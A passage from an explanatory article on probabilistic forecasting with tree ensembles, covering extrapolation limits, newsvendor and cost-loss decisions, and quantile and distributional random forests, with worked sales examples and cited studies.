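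Fang and colleagues had to change the boosting algorithm to justify these formulas. Their main version fits each new tree to the errors of a random subset of the earlier trees, then averages the trees and rescales the result. The theory also requires that the splits do not depend on the outcomes used to set the leaf values. Ordinary gradient boosting does not meet these conditions.

In simulations, the prediction intervals reached their target coverage after they were adjusted using held-out data. The reproduction intervals missed their target, and the confidence intervals did not reliably reach theirs at individual test points. The method also estimates a single σ for all inputs, so it cannot show that some cases have noisier outcomes than others.

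### Why trees can agree and all be wrong

Suppose a product's weekly sales rise by 2 units a week, from about 102 in week 1 to about 300 in week 100, with a little random variation. The week number is the only input, and each leaf holds about five weeks. The last leaf of a typical tree covers weeks 96 to 100 and returns about 296. Every later week is above the highest split threshold, so it falls into the same leaf. The forecast for week 150 is therefore about 296, although sales would reach 400 if the trend continued.

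The trees' last leaves differ slightly, so their forecasts may differ by a few units, but they differ by the same amount in week 150 as in week 101. Adding the variance within the leaves doesn't help, because each tree's last leaf contains only sales from around weeks 96 to 100. Both model uncertainty and outcome noise therefore look small, and any interval built from them stays near 296. Using the previous week's sales as an input leads to the same problem once sales exceed the highest threshold. Malinin and colleagues saw this in their boosted ensembles too, which behaved outside the training region as they did at its edge.

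Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which draw many versions of a tree ensemble to represent model uncertainty, have the same weakness. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) reports that standard BART models never place a split beyond the training data, so they greatly understate the uncertainty there.

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering data sets. On five of them, the hardest test used only cases beyond the training range, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data. Beyond that range, the tree-based intervals stopped changing, as they do in the sales example. Other methods had trouble with unfamiliar conditions too. Across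 the 11 methods that always returned an interval, average coverage in the hardest tests was between 40% and 75%.

Some methods add a model that can extrapolate. Wang and colleagues fit a Gaussian process inside each leaf and use it for cases outside that leaf's training range. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In their simulations, this method brought coverage close to the target without making the intervals much wider. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses trees to set the parameters of a separate forecasting model, which can produce values beyond the training range. A simpler precaution is to check whether each input of a new case lies within its training range. In the sales example, this check would raise a warning in week 101.

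## The argument for forecasting a whole distribution

A distribution is harder to estimate than a mean, and the spread of the trees' forecasts offers no shortcut. Tyralis and Papacharalampous nevertheless hold that machine-learning forecasts should take the form of probability distributions. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. People use forecasts to make decisions, and an error in one direction often costs them more than an equal error in the other.
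2. The best decision then depends on more than the mean.
3. The users of a forecast face different costs, which the forecaster often doesn't know.
4. The forecaster can estimate the distribution well enough to improve their decisions.

If all four premises hold, the forecaster should supply the distribution and let each user work out the best action from it. But each premise has exceptions, and in some of them a single number is at least as useful to the user.

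### How much to stock

Forecast errors in one direction often do more harm than errors in the other. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from hospital planning, power grids, finance and flood protection. Running out of hospital beds, for instance, is usually worse than having a few empty. According to *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026), a retail manager has to weigh the cost of holding stock against the penalty for running out, and the mean of demand is not enough for that.

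The standard model of this choice is the newsvendor problem, which Pury (2025), in *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem*, dates to 1888. A seller decides in the morning how many newspapers to buy and cannot buy more during the day. Let *u* be the cost of each unit of demand that the seller can't meet, and *o* the cost of each unit left over. With a stock of *q* and a demand of *y*, the day's cost is

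*u* × (*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*

*o* × (*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*

This cost is *u* + *o* times the pinball loss at level *u* / (*u* + *o*), so the seller should stock the *u* / (*u* + *o*) quantile of demand. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, derive the same rule by comparing the expected costs of stocking *q* and *q* + 1 units. With probability *F*(*q*) the extra unit is left over and costs *o*, and otherwise it saves *u*, so it is worth adding while *F*(*q*) is below *u* / (*u* + *o*). The best stock is the median of demand if both errors cost the same, and the 0.9 quantile if a shortage costs nine times as much as a leftover.

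The slow-selling product from leaf A has a demand of 0 with probability 0.7, and of 3, 5 or 12 with probability 0.1 each. If a missed sale costs the shop 6 and a leftover unit costs 1, the rule gives a level of 6/7, or about 0.86. Since *F*(3) is 0.8 and *F*(5) is 0.9, the shop should stock 5 units.

| Stock | Expected units left over | Expected units short | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
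| 2 (the mean) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Stocking the mean costs 24% more than stocking 5 units. The product in leaf B has the same mean, but its demand is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Here *F*(2) is already 0.9, so the best stock is 2, at an expected cost of 0.7. A shop that knows only the means could add a safety margin of 3 units to every forecast. This would give the right stock for the first product but raise the expected cost of the second from 0.7 to 3.0.

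The rule covers one selling period without reordering. If unsold units stay on the shelf for the next day, or deliveries take a week, the shop needs a forecast that covers several days together.

### When to take precautions

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting. Meteorologists analyse them with the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Protection costs *C*. Without protection, a harmful event causes a loss of *L*. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so the user should act when

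*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a gardener can cover some plants for 50 and would lose 500 if frost killed them. The ratio is 0.1, so the gardener should cover the plants whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. Tonight's mean forecast is 2°C. If the temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1°C, the chance of frost is about 2%, and the expected loss without covers is 11. With a standard deviation of 3°C, the chance is 25% and the expected loss is 126. The gardener should leave the plants uncovered in one case and cover them in the other, although the mean is the same. (If covers save only some of the plants, *L* is the part of the loss that they prevent.)

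A quantile can replace the probability here. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a user with a ratio of 0.1 who wants to prepare for rain. This user should act if the chance of rain is above 10% or, equivalently, if the 0.9 quantile of rainfall is above zero.

### When the mean is enough

The mean does determine the best action for some costs, such as one that grows with the square of the distance between the action and the outcome, because the mean minimises expected squared error. Under this cost the shop should stock 2 units of each product. But few shops have a cost like this, where being ten units short costs the same as having ten left over and a hundred times as much as being one unit short.

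Even at the best stock level, the expected cost is proportional to the variance of demand, which is 69 times as large for the product in leaf A as for the one in leaf B. So a manager who has to budget for errors, or decide whether a more flexible supplier is worth the money, needs to know the variance even though it doesn't affect how much to stock.

The mean is also enough when the cost of each action changes linearly with the outcome, as *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) notes. Suppose one courier charges 10 a day plus 1 per parcel, and another charges 4 per parcel. If the shop sends 2 parcels a day on average, the couriers cost 12 and 8 a day on average, whether the shop sends about 2 parcels every day or usually none and occasionally 12. The newsvendor's cost, however, changes slope where demand equals stock, so its average depends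 on how often demand is above or below stock, and by how much.

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) also includes people with little at stake, such as someone choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt, among those who can manage with one number. None of these users needs a distribution to decide what to do.

### One forecast for many users

The cost of a shortage varies from shop to shop. The table shows four shops that sell the product from leaf A. Each loses 1 on a leftover unit.

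| Cost of a unit short | Quantile level | Best stock | Expected cost | Expected cost of stocking the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 5 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 12 | 10.0 | 28.0 |

All four shops can work out their best stock level from the same distribution. The mean is not the best level for any of them, though the second shop loses very little by using it. Giving every shop the 0.9 quantile would not work either, because the first shop would then stock 5 units at an expected cost of 4.4, which is worse than stocking the mean.

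The same effect appears in real weather forecasts. A single forecast either predicts an event or doesn't, so every user receives the same warning, whatever their precautions cost. A set of alternative forecasts gives a probability, and each user can choose how high it must be before they act. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares the two by their relative economic value, which is 0 if a forecast saves a user no more than knowing how often the event usually occurs, and 1 if it saves as much as a perfect forecast would. For unusually warm temperatures one day ahead, the single forecast had positive value for users with cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the set had positive value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. For unusually cold temperatures, the range was 0.05 to 0.71 for the single forecast and 0.01 to 0.89 for the set.

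The set also gave more value than the single forecast to the users it helped most, about 0.7 against 0.47 at one day ahead and about 0.26 against less than 0.05 at ten days. It may not have been better for every user, because from the seventh day on its value shifted towards users with low ratios, while the single forecast of warm events kept a small value for ratios above about 0.3.

Forecasters rarely know each user's costs, so they usually can't send each one a tailored number. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for weather-dependent decisions with explicitly stated cost functions and found none. They suggest that such costs may often be too commercially or politically sensitive to publish. Raftery observes that most people don't themselves know how they value different losses, and may refuse to say when the choice is between money and lives. Scientists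 at the International Whaling Commission, for example, saw no feasible way to agree on how to weigh the killing of a whale against its benefit to Inuit communities. They agreed instead to keep the risk of a shrinking whale population at 5%, and needed a distribution to find the corresponding quota.

### When one quantile is enough

A shop that forecasts for itself knows its costs, at least roughly. Raftery thinks people can often say how many times worse one kind of error is than the other, even if they can't fully describe their costs. The newsvendor rule requires only that ratio. The shop with costs of 6 and 1 can train a gradient boosting model with pinball loss at level 6/7 and stock the amount the model predicts, since knowing the rest of the distribution would not change its order.

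Estimating the distribution first may even be a disadvantage. According to *Bilevel Optimization for Feature Selection in the Data-Driven Newsvendor Problem* (2022), the lopsided costs then don't affect the estimation, so the fitting doesn't give extra weight to the errors that matter most to the seller. In 2012, Beutel and Minner proposed skipping this step and fitting a formula that turns the inputs directly into an order quantity, chosen to give the lowest cost on past data.

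This objection is decisive for a single user, but only if the cost ratio stays fixed. If the cost of a leftover unit rises from 1 to 2, the right quantile level falls from 0.86 to 0.75 and the best stock falls from 5 units to 3. The shop can read the new quantity off a full distribution, but if it had modeled only one quantile, it would have to train another model.

Even a forecaster with many unknown users may not need the whole distribution, because a moderately long list of well-chosen statistics can replace it for many purposes. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) studies how many statistics are enough to choose a nearly optimal action for every loss function in a large family. The outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the family contains all loss functions that are convex (their slope never decreases) and change no faster than a fixed rate.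 If users accept an expected loss up to ε above the minimum, the number of statistics needed grows roughly like 1/ε^(2/3), so making ε a thousand times smaller takes about a hundred times as many. The result does not cover losses that jump at a threshold, such as when frost kills plants at 0°C.

### The burden on readers

Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, note that single-number forecasts remain popular partly because they are easier to communicate and often fit the performance targets that organisations already have, although they can also create an "illusion of precision". Raftery writes that adding a range to a best guess triples the reader's mental load. He also suspects that decision-makers prefer a single number because they can more easily blame the forecaster if it is wrong.

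Explaining the uncertainty in simpler language only partly solves the problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that users interpret even common verbal terms inconsistently, and that they often misread statements of uncertainty because they struggle with numbers or are mentally overloaded.

The experiments that Raftery reviews are more encouraging. Participants made better weather-related decisions when they received reliable probabilities, though the wording mattered. In one experiment, participants decided whether to issue an advisory for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when given the probability of winds above that speed, and far more when given the probability of winds below it, although either number can be calculated from the other. In another experiment, participants received advice on the best decision given their costs. They followed it only if they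 could also see the probabilities, which suggests that hiding uncertainty can make good advice less persuasive.

A forecaster can also estimate a distribution and show only the part that matters. Once the whaling scientists had settled on the 5th percentile, policymakers mostly ignored the rest of the distribution, so the forecast was no harder to use than a single best guess. For readers who want more than one number, Koster and Krüger (2025), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, reduce a forest's distribution to a few outcomes with probabilities. In their example, a random forest predicted one man's salary from 171 past observations with different weights. The simplified version kept five, ranging from about €52,000 to €100,000. Across all test cases, simplifying to five outcomes made the distributions about 6% worse on a standard score but reduced the squared error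 of the mean forecast by about 3%.

The effort of reading a distribution therefore limits how much of it to display, but is seldom a reason not to estimate it. Nobody has to make this effort when software uses the forecast to place the order. The effort favours a single number only for low-stakes decisions, where it may outweigh the benefit of a better choice.

### When a distribution misleads

The most serious objection is that the estimated distribution may be inaccurate. The true distribution always leads to the best decision on average, but *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) points out that a fitted model only approximates it. The model's errors may lie exactly where they affect the user's costs most.

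Suppose a forecaster gives the product from leaf A a 90% chance of selling nothing and a 10% chance of selling 20 units. The mean of this distribution, 2, is correct. But *F*(0) is 0.9, so a shop following the newsvendor rule would stock nothing, at an actual expected cost of 12.0. If the forecaster had supplied only the mean and the shop had stocked that amount, the expected cost would have been 9.8.

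Ordinary sampling error is less harmful in this example. Suppose the shop doesn't know the distribution but has recorded demand on ten unrelated days. It stocks the 6/7 quantile of those figures, which is the second highest. The expected cost, averaged over all possible samples, is 9.2. Knowing the true distribution would lower the cost to 7.9, so sampling error loses most of the possible saving. But stocking the average of the same ten figures would cost at least 9.8.

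Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, made the same comparison with a random forest. They simulated a company that supplies twelve locations from five warehouses. It can produce goods in advance, or at the last minute for a higher price, and three inputs help to predict demand. When the company planned as if the forest's point forecasts were certain, its costs soon stopped falling as the training data grew and stayed above the minimum achievable, because the plan ignored the uncertainty that remained once the inputs were known. The company was also simulated using the same forest to weight past demands by their relevance and choosing the plan with the lowest weighted average cost. With enough data, this method's costs approached the minimum.

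With fewer than about 64 cases, however, most methods that used the inputs did worse than one that ignored them and weighted all past demands equally. The forest-weighted plan did no worse than this simple method, even with so few cases.

More data won't correct a distribution estimated from biased records. Shops usually record sales, which, as Rossi and colleagues point out, leave out demand from customers who found the shelf empty. If the shop never had more than 5 units of leaf A's product, it would have recorded the day with a demand of 12 as 5 sales. The mean would fall from 2 to 1.3, and the 0.95 quantile from 12 to 5. The shop whose shortages cost 19 per unit would then stock 5 units, at an expected cost of 17.0 instead of 10.0. This error affects point forecasts too, but it can be much larger in the high quantiles that cautious users need.

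Wrong assumptions can have a similar effect. Standard formulas for prediction intervals often assume a correct model and normal errors with constant variance. Zaborowski and colleagues warn that these formulas may understate the uncertainty when the assumptions fail. On 14,407 monthly series, methods that learned from past forecast errors improved on the standard distributions by up to 4.6% on average. Organisations can add such methods to an existing point-forecasting system, so they can often fix a bad distribution at little expense. However, Besher and colleagues compared several families of methods on different kinds of data and found that none was consistently the best.

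A good general score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Raeth and Ludwig compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on forecasts for Europe in 2021, and the two scored similarly for temperature 15 days ahead. In simulated decisions about frost protection, the machine-learning forecasts led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, but up to 11% higher for sensitive ones. Raeth and Ludwig had to assume the costs, so the percentages don't describe real farms, but they show that the better of two distributions can depend on who uses it. Landsgesell and colleagues extend Gneiting's advice about point forecasts to distributions. Whoever requests a distribution should say in advance how they will score it, because with limited data a model fits some parts of the distribution better than others.

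An imperfect distribution can still be useful if it is calibrated, that is, if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) shows that calibration is often enough to estimate the value of outcomes correctly, even if the model is otherwise wrong. Suppose half of a shop's products behave like leaf A and half like leaf B, and the forecaster issues the same pooled distribution for all of them. With costs of 6 and 1, the shop would stock 3 units of each product. The pooled distribution implies an average cost of 4.85 per product, which is what the shop would pay. Calibration therefore makes the shop's cost estimate accurate, but it doesn't guarantee the best decision, since separate distributions would reduce the cost to 4.30.

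Users can also hedge against a wrong distribution by ordering more cautiously. In *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024), orders that allowed for a wrong demand model could raise profits when conditions became much worse than in the training data, but could reduce profits when conditions stayed the same or improved.

This objection defeats the conclusion wherever an estimated distribution leads to costlier decisions than a point forecast would, but not every estimate does. A shop can check before it relies on the forecasts by comparing what ordering the recommended quantile would have cost in a later test period with what its current rule, such as the mean plus a fixed margin, would have cost. The test needs records of demand, or at least of the days when the shelf was empty, and enough busy days to show what shortages cost.

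## Getting a distribution from a random forest

A random forest trained for point forecasts can also produce a predictive distribution. Its point forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes, and the weights can serve as the probabilities of those outcomes. *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) introduced a forecasting method based on this idea.

### Weights instead of averages

Suppose a forest of three trees forecasts a product's sales for a new day. The day falls into leaves with past sales of {10, 12}, {12, 15, 30} and {12, 60}, where each 12 comes from the same past day. The trees' means are 11, 19 and 36, so the forest forecasts their average, 22.

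The same forecast results from giving each tree a third of the total weight and dividing that third equally among the days in its leaf. The day with 10 sales receives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The day with 12 sales receives a share from every tree, for a total of 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/6 = 4/9.

| Past sales | Weight | Total weight up to this value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 4/9 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 1/9 | 0.72 |
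| 30 | 1/9 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 1/6 | 1.00 |

The weighted mean is again 22. The last column is a cumulative distribution function, so it also gives a median of 12 and a 0.9 quantile of 60. The forest's estimated probability of sales of 12 or fewer is 61%, which can't be determined from the forecast of 22 alone.

For a forest of *B* trees, the weight of past case *i* for a new case with inputs *x* is

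*w*_i(*x*) = (1 / *B*) × [*w*_i1(*x*) + *w*_i2(*x*) + … + *w*_iB(*x*)]

If case *i* is in the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *b*, then *w*_ib(*x*) is 1 divided by the number of cases in that leaf. Otherwise it is 0. Meinshausen's algorithm has three steps:

1. Grow the trees as in an ordinary random forest, but keep every outcome in each leaf, not just the mean.
2. Send the new case down all the trees and compute the weights.
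3. For any value *y*, add up the weights of the past outcomes at or below *y*. This sum estimates *F*(*y*), and the τ quantile is the smallest *y* at which it reaches τ.

A single forest gives every quantile, and a higher level never gives a lower quantile. Separate models for each level offer no such guarantee.

*Package quantregForest*, by Meinshausen and Heinze, describes R software that stores only one randomly chosen outcome per leaf. With 1,000 trees, the distribution consists of 1,000 stored outcomes, and a case with a weight of 4/9 supplies about four ninths of them. The level set forecaster of Hasson, Wang and colleagues (2021) also builds a distribution from past outcomes, but it works with any point-forecasting model because it pools past cases with similar forecasts.

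### What more data can achieve

Meinshausen proved that the method is consistent, meaning that for any given inputs, the largest gap between the estimated and true distribution functions shrinks towards zero as the training data grow.

The proof splits the error into two parts. The first arises because the forest estimates a distribution from a limited number of outcomes. It vanishes if every leaf holds more and more cases, so that no single outcome keeps a noticeable weight. The second arises because the cases in a leaf have slightly different inputs from the new case, and therefore slightly different distributions. It vanishes if the leaves cover an ever narrower range of every input.

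Meinshausen's conditions ensure both. The number of cases in each leaf must grow, while each leaf's share of the data falls to zero. At every node, each input must have some minimum chance of being chosen for the split, and each split must leave a minimum share of the cases on each side. The true distribution must change gradually with the inputs, and its distribution function must keep rising as the outcome increases, which excludes counts such as daily unit sales. The training cases must also be independent, which successive days of sales usually are not.

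Under these conditions, the way the trees choose their splits hardly matters, because the random choice of inputs alone eventually narrows the leaves in every direction. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the simulation by Hothorn and Zeileis, in which a quantile regression forest missed a jump in variance even with 10,000 cases. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how many cases are enough. It also holds for a single tree, although Meinshausen found that a single tree performs far worse than a large forest.

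Meinshausen tested the method on five small data sets of 51 to 506 cases, at seven quantile levels from 0.005 to 0.995. None of the competing linear or tree-based methods had a significantly lower pinball loss on any data set. The 95% prediction intervals, which ran from the 0.025 to the 0.975 quantile, missed only 10 of 506 Boston house prices but 5 of 51 outcomes in data on fuel use. The intervals varied greatly in width, and on some days the method could forecast the next day's ozone level five times as precisely as on others.

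### Thin tails

The mean-based splits are one weakness of quantile regression forests. Another is that only a few cases determine the tails of the predicted distribution. In the three-tree example, one past day determines every quantile above 0.83. If that day had brought 90 sales instead of 60, the 0.9 quantile would rise from 60 to 90 and the median would stay at 12.

Larger forests spread the weight more widely, but often not by much. Koster and Krüger measured the weights on 18 data sets, each with more than 4,500 training cases. On 14 of them, the 50 largest weights made up more than half of the total on average. An estimate of the 0.99 quantile can then depend on just a few outcomes.

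No quantile can exceed the highest outcome in the training data either, for the same reason that a tree cannot follow a rising trend. In the example, even the 0.999 quantile is 60.

### Fitting a distribution with the weights

A forecaster can fill in the tails by assuming a family of distributions with a few adjustable parameters, such as the normal. Schlosser, Hothorn and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Regression Forests for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasting in Complex Terrain*, use the forest's weights to estimate those parameters. For a new case, they choose the parameters θ that maximise

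*w*_1(*x*) × log *f*(*y*_1; θ) + … + *w*_n(*x*) × log *f*(*y*_n; θ)

where *f* is the density of the assumed distribution. This is maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution, except that relevant cases count for more.

If we fit a normal distribution, its parameters are the weighted mean and the weighted standard deviation, which are 22 and 17.9 in the example. The 0.99 quantile is now 64, which is above any past outcome in the leaves, and it depends on all five past days. However, the chosen family may be wrong. Here, the normal distribution gives an 11% chance of negative sales.

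For daily rainfall, Schlosser and colleagues avoided that problem with a normal distribution censored at zero. Censoring moves all the probability below zero to exactly zero, which represents a dry day.

They also changed how the trees split. At each node, the algorithm fits the distribution to the cases in that node and computes a score for each case and parameter, which is the slope of the case's log-likelihood with respect to that parameter. For the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the score is positive if the outcome lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, and negative if it lies closer. The algorithm then tests whether the scores are associated with any input, splits on the input with the strongest association, and stops when no association is significant.

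The 20 sales figures in leaves A and B come from the two products with the same mean but different spreads. The average score for the standard deviation is 0.37 in leaf A and −0.37 in leaf B. The test can therefore detect an input that separates the two products, even though that input makes no difference to the mean.

Schlosser and colleagues forecast July rainfall at 95 weather stations in and around the Austrian Alps, using 80 inputs from numerical weather predictions. They compared their forests with three other models that also used the censored normal distribution. One of the three relied on meteorologists' knowledge to select its inputs. The forests, which needed no such knowledge, did at least as well as all three and sometimes clearly better. Because all four models assumed the same distribution, the comparison doesn't show how the forests would do if that distribution fitted poorly.

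Modeling only the tail may be enough for extreme quantiles. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin, 2025) cites extremal random forests, a 2024 method that uses a forest's weights to fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes.

### Splitting on whole distributions

The distributional random forests of Ćevid and colleagues don't assume a family of distributions. They keep Meinshausen's weights but choose each split by comparing the whole distributions of the two resulting groups, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy.

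A fast version of the rule draws random frequencies ω and replaces each outcome *y* with the numbers cos(ω*y*) and sin(ω*y*). As Koemen shows, it then applies the same formula as mean-based splitting to these new numbers. Take leaves A and B again, with ω = π/2. The average cosine is 0.8 in leaf A and −0.8 in leaf B, and the average sine is 0 in both. The gain from separating them is

(10 × 10 / 20²) × (0.8 − (−0.8))² = 0.64

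The same formula applied to the sales themselves gives zero. Using a single frequency can also miss the difference. For example, with ω = π, both average cosines are 0.6. The rule therefore combines many frequencies.

This approach also handles several outcomes at once. Suppose two products sell well on the same days during the tourist season, but on different days during the rest of the year. If each product's own distribution stays the same all year, splitting on the season would not improve a separate forest for either product. But the season affects the distribution of their combined sales, which matters to a shop whose van can deliver only a limited total. With several outcomes, the splitting rule applies each frequency to a random weighted sum of the outcomes, so it can detect changes in how they vary together. The forest gives each past day one weight that covers both products, so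 the shop can estimate the chance that both sell more than 20 units by adding up the weights of the days when both did.

Koemen found the clearest benefit in such cases. In one simulation where the inputs changed only the dependence between the outcomes, every distribution-based rule gave better joint forecasts than mean-based splitting in all five paired runs, while the forecasts for each outcome alone barely changed. The rule of Ćevid and colleagues also did better on real data with two energy-use outcomes for each building. More elaborate versions of the rule did not bring systematic improvement.

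One forest can estimate many quantities, and the estimates are consistent with one another. But as Ćevid and colleagues acknowledge, the trees may split on inputs that affect the distribution but not the quantity of interest, which leaves fewer cases for estimating that quantity.

Such splits can also help. Suppose ice-cream and sunscreen sales both rise with the temperature but are otherwise unrelated. At a given temperature, the slope of ice-cream sales against sunscreen sales is zero, but in pooled data it is close to one. A forest that splits only where this slope seems to differ may overlook temperature, because the slope looks similar in every broad group. In a simulation of this kind by Ćevid and colleagues, with 300 cases and 30 inputs, the distributional forest gave better estimates than a forest that targeted the slope.

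### Trees that split on CRPS

*Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts* (Duchemin and Obozinski, 2026) grows trees using the CRPS, an error score for a whole predictive distribution. At each node, the splitting rule uses a group's own outcomes as the forecast distribution and averages the CRPS over them. This average equals half the mean absolute difference between two outcomes drawn at random from the group, with replacement. For the 20 sales figures from leaves A and B, it is 1.14. Separating the two leaves lowers it to 0.88, which counts in favour of this split.

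Computing this score directly for every possible split is too slow, because the time grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of cases. Duchemin and Obozinski derived a formula that updates the score as each case moves from one side of the split to the other. With suitable data structures, the formula reduces the time to roughly that of sorting the cases.

They also corrected a bias that makes trees grow too large. The distribution of a group's outcomes always fits those same outcomes too well, and a leaf with a single case gets a score of zero, the best possible. Multiplying the score of a group of *n* cases by *n*² / (*n* − 1)² gives the score for predicting each case from the others. With this correction, a split can make the score worse, and the tree stops growing when no split improves it. In a simulation with 600 cases and very deep trees, 90% prediction intervals covered only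 73% of outcomes without the correction and 87% with it.

A second version of the method chooses splits using the sum of the pinball losses at several quantile levels. The table compares both versions with quantile regression forests on six data sets. Each figure is the average CRPS over 300 random training sets of 1,000 cases, and lower is better.

| Data set | Quantile regression forest | Splits on 19 quantiles | Splits on CRPS |
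|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| GPU | 104.35 | 97.15 | 94.83 |
| Turbine | 1.31 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Cycle | 4.11 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Red wine | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| White wine | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The CRPS trees did better on four data sets and worse on both wine sets. Mean-based splitting also did better on wine quality in Koemen's tests. Splitting on 19 quantiles looks like the safer choice here, since it never did worse than the standard forest. But no forest was best on every data set. On the turbine data, a set of linear quantile models scored 0.58, about half the error of the best forest.

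The forests in this comparison differ in how they combine their trees as well as in their split rule. Duchemin and Obozinski averaged the trees' quantiles in their own forests because, in preliminary tests, this worked as well as averaging the distributions, or slightly better. The choice can matter a great deal when there are few trees. In the three-tree example, the trees' 0.9 quantiles are 12, 30 and 60. Their average is 34, while the 0.9 quantile of the weighted distribution is 60.

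### Tuning a forest for quantiles

Forecasters can also improve the quantiles of an ordinary forest by tuning its settings. Small leaves concentrate the weight on a few cases, while large leaves mix cases with different means and so widen the distribution. Users commonly choose the leaf size and the number of inputs considered at each node to minimise the squared error of the mean forecast, but those settings may not suit the 0.1 or 0.9 quantile.

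Berkowitz and colleagues propose tuning each quantile separately. For every combination of settings, they use the out-of-bag cases to compute

|share of outcomes at or below their predicted τ quantile − τ|

and keep the combination with the smallest value. If 14% of the outcomes fall at or below their predicted 0.1 quantiles, for example, the loss is 0.04.

They tested this on 108 kinds of simulated data with normally distributed outcomes, between 300 and 2,500 training cases, and 4 or 10 inputs. For each kind, they generated ten data sets and checked whether the average error in the coverage of the 0.1 quantile differed detectably from zero. With the new tuning, they detected no bias in 95 of the 108 kinds, close to the 97 that the best settings in hindsight would have achieved. With the default settings, the number was 37, and tuning for the mean lowered it to 30. For the median, the new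 tuning brought no benefit.

When ten continuous inputs all had a strong effect, the forest's quantiles were biased even with the best settings, and increasing the training data from 2,500 to 50,000 cases reduced the bias by only about 0.003. A tree with a limited number of leaves can only crudely approximate a smooth surface in ten dimensions.

The new loss also measures coverage only on average. A 0.1 quantile that is too high for half the products and too low for the rest can receive a perfect score. In the simulations, the coverage errors for individual cases were about as large with the new tuning as with the default settings. For a prediction interval, the method tunes a separate forest for each end, so it no longer produces a single distribution or guarantees that quantiles never cross. Out-of-bag cases are also a problem with time series, because the trees that predict them may have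 trained on later days. A forecaster could compute the same loss on a later validation period instead.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Koster and Krüger simplify a trained forest without retraining it. For each new case, they keep the *k* largest weights, set the others to zero and rescale the kept weights to sum to one. In the three-tree example, setting *k* = 3 leaves the outcomes 10, 12 and 60, with probabilities of 21%, 57% and 21%. The mean changes only from 22 to 21.9.

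They tested the method on the 18 data sets above, which include house prices, bicycle rentals and taxi tips. Each forest had 1,000 trees and was trained on 70% of the data. The table shows the median error across the data sets, relative to the full forest.

| Weights kept | CRPS of the distribution | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
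| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Twenty past cases are typically enough to match a distribution that may draw on thousands. With ten, the typical loss is 5%, and with fewer it rises quickly. On every data set, even three outcomes did about as well as the full forest's median treated as a certain forecast, or better.

With three outcomes, the CRPS was 12% lower than the full forest's on Brazilian house prices, but 50% higher on another data set. Simplifying also works poorly when the inputs carry little information, as with transport delays in Zurich, because the best forecast then spreads its weight over nearly all past cases. Tuning the forest for a very small *k* helps. With three outcomes, it reduced the typical loss from 25% to 20%, whereas tuning for the full forest increased it to 31%.

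Discarding information can improve a forecast. Koster and Krüger explain this with a simple model in which a few past cases truly deserve large weights and many deserve small ones. The forest estimates all of these weights with some error, so dropping the small ones removes their errors as well as the information they contain.

In one version of the model, 5 of 100 cases account for 80% of the true probability, and the forest estimates their weights precisely. If its estimates of the other 95 weights are very noisy, the expected squared error is 0.892 with all the weights and 0.880 with only the top five. If those estimates are precise too, the error with all the weights falls to 0.872, and dropping the small weights increases it.

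The CRPS averages over the whole distribution, so these results do not show that the simplified forecast is good enough in the tails. When only five outcomes remain, the 0.95 quantile will often be the largest of them. A shop that needs a high quantile should keep the full set of weights.

### Amazon's forests for new products

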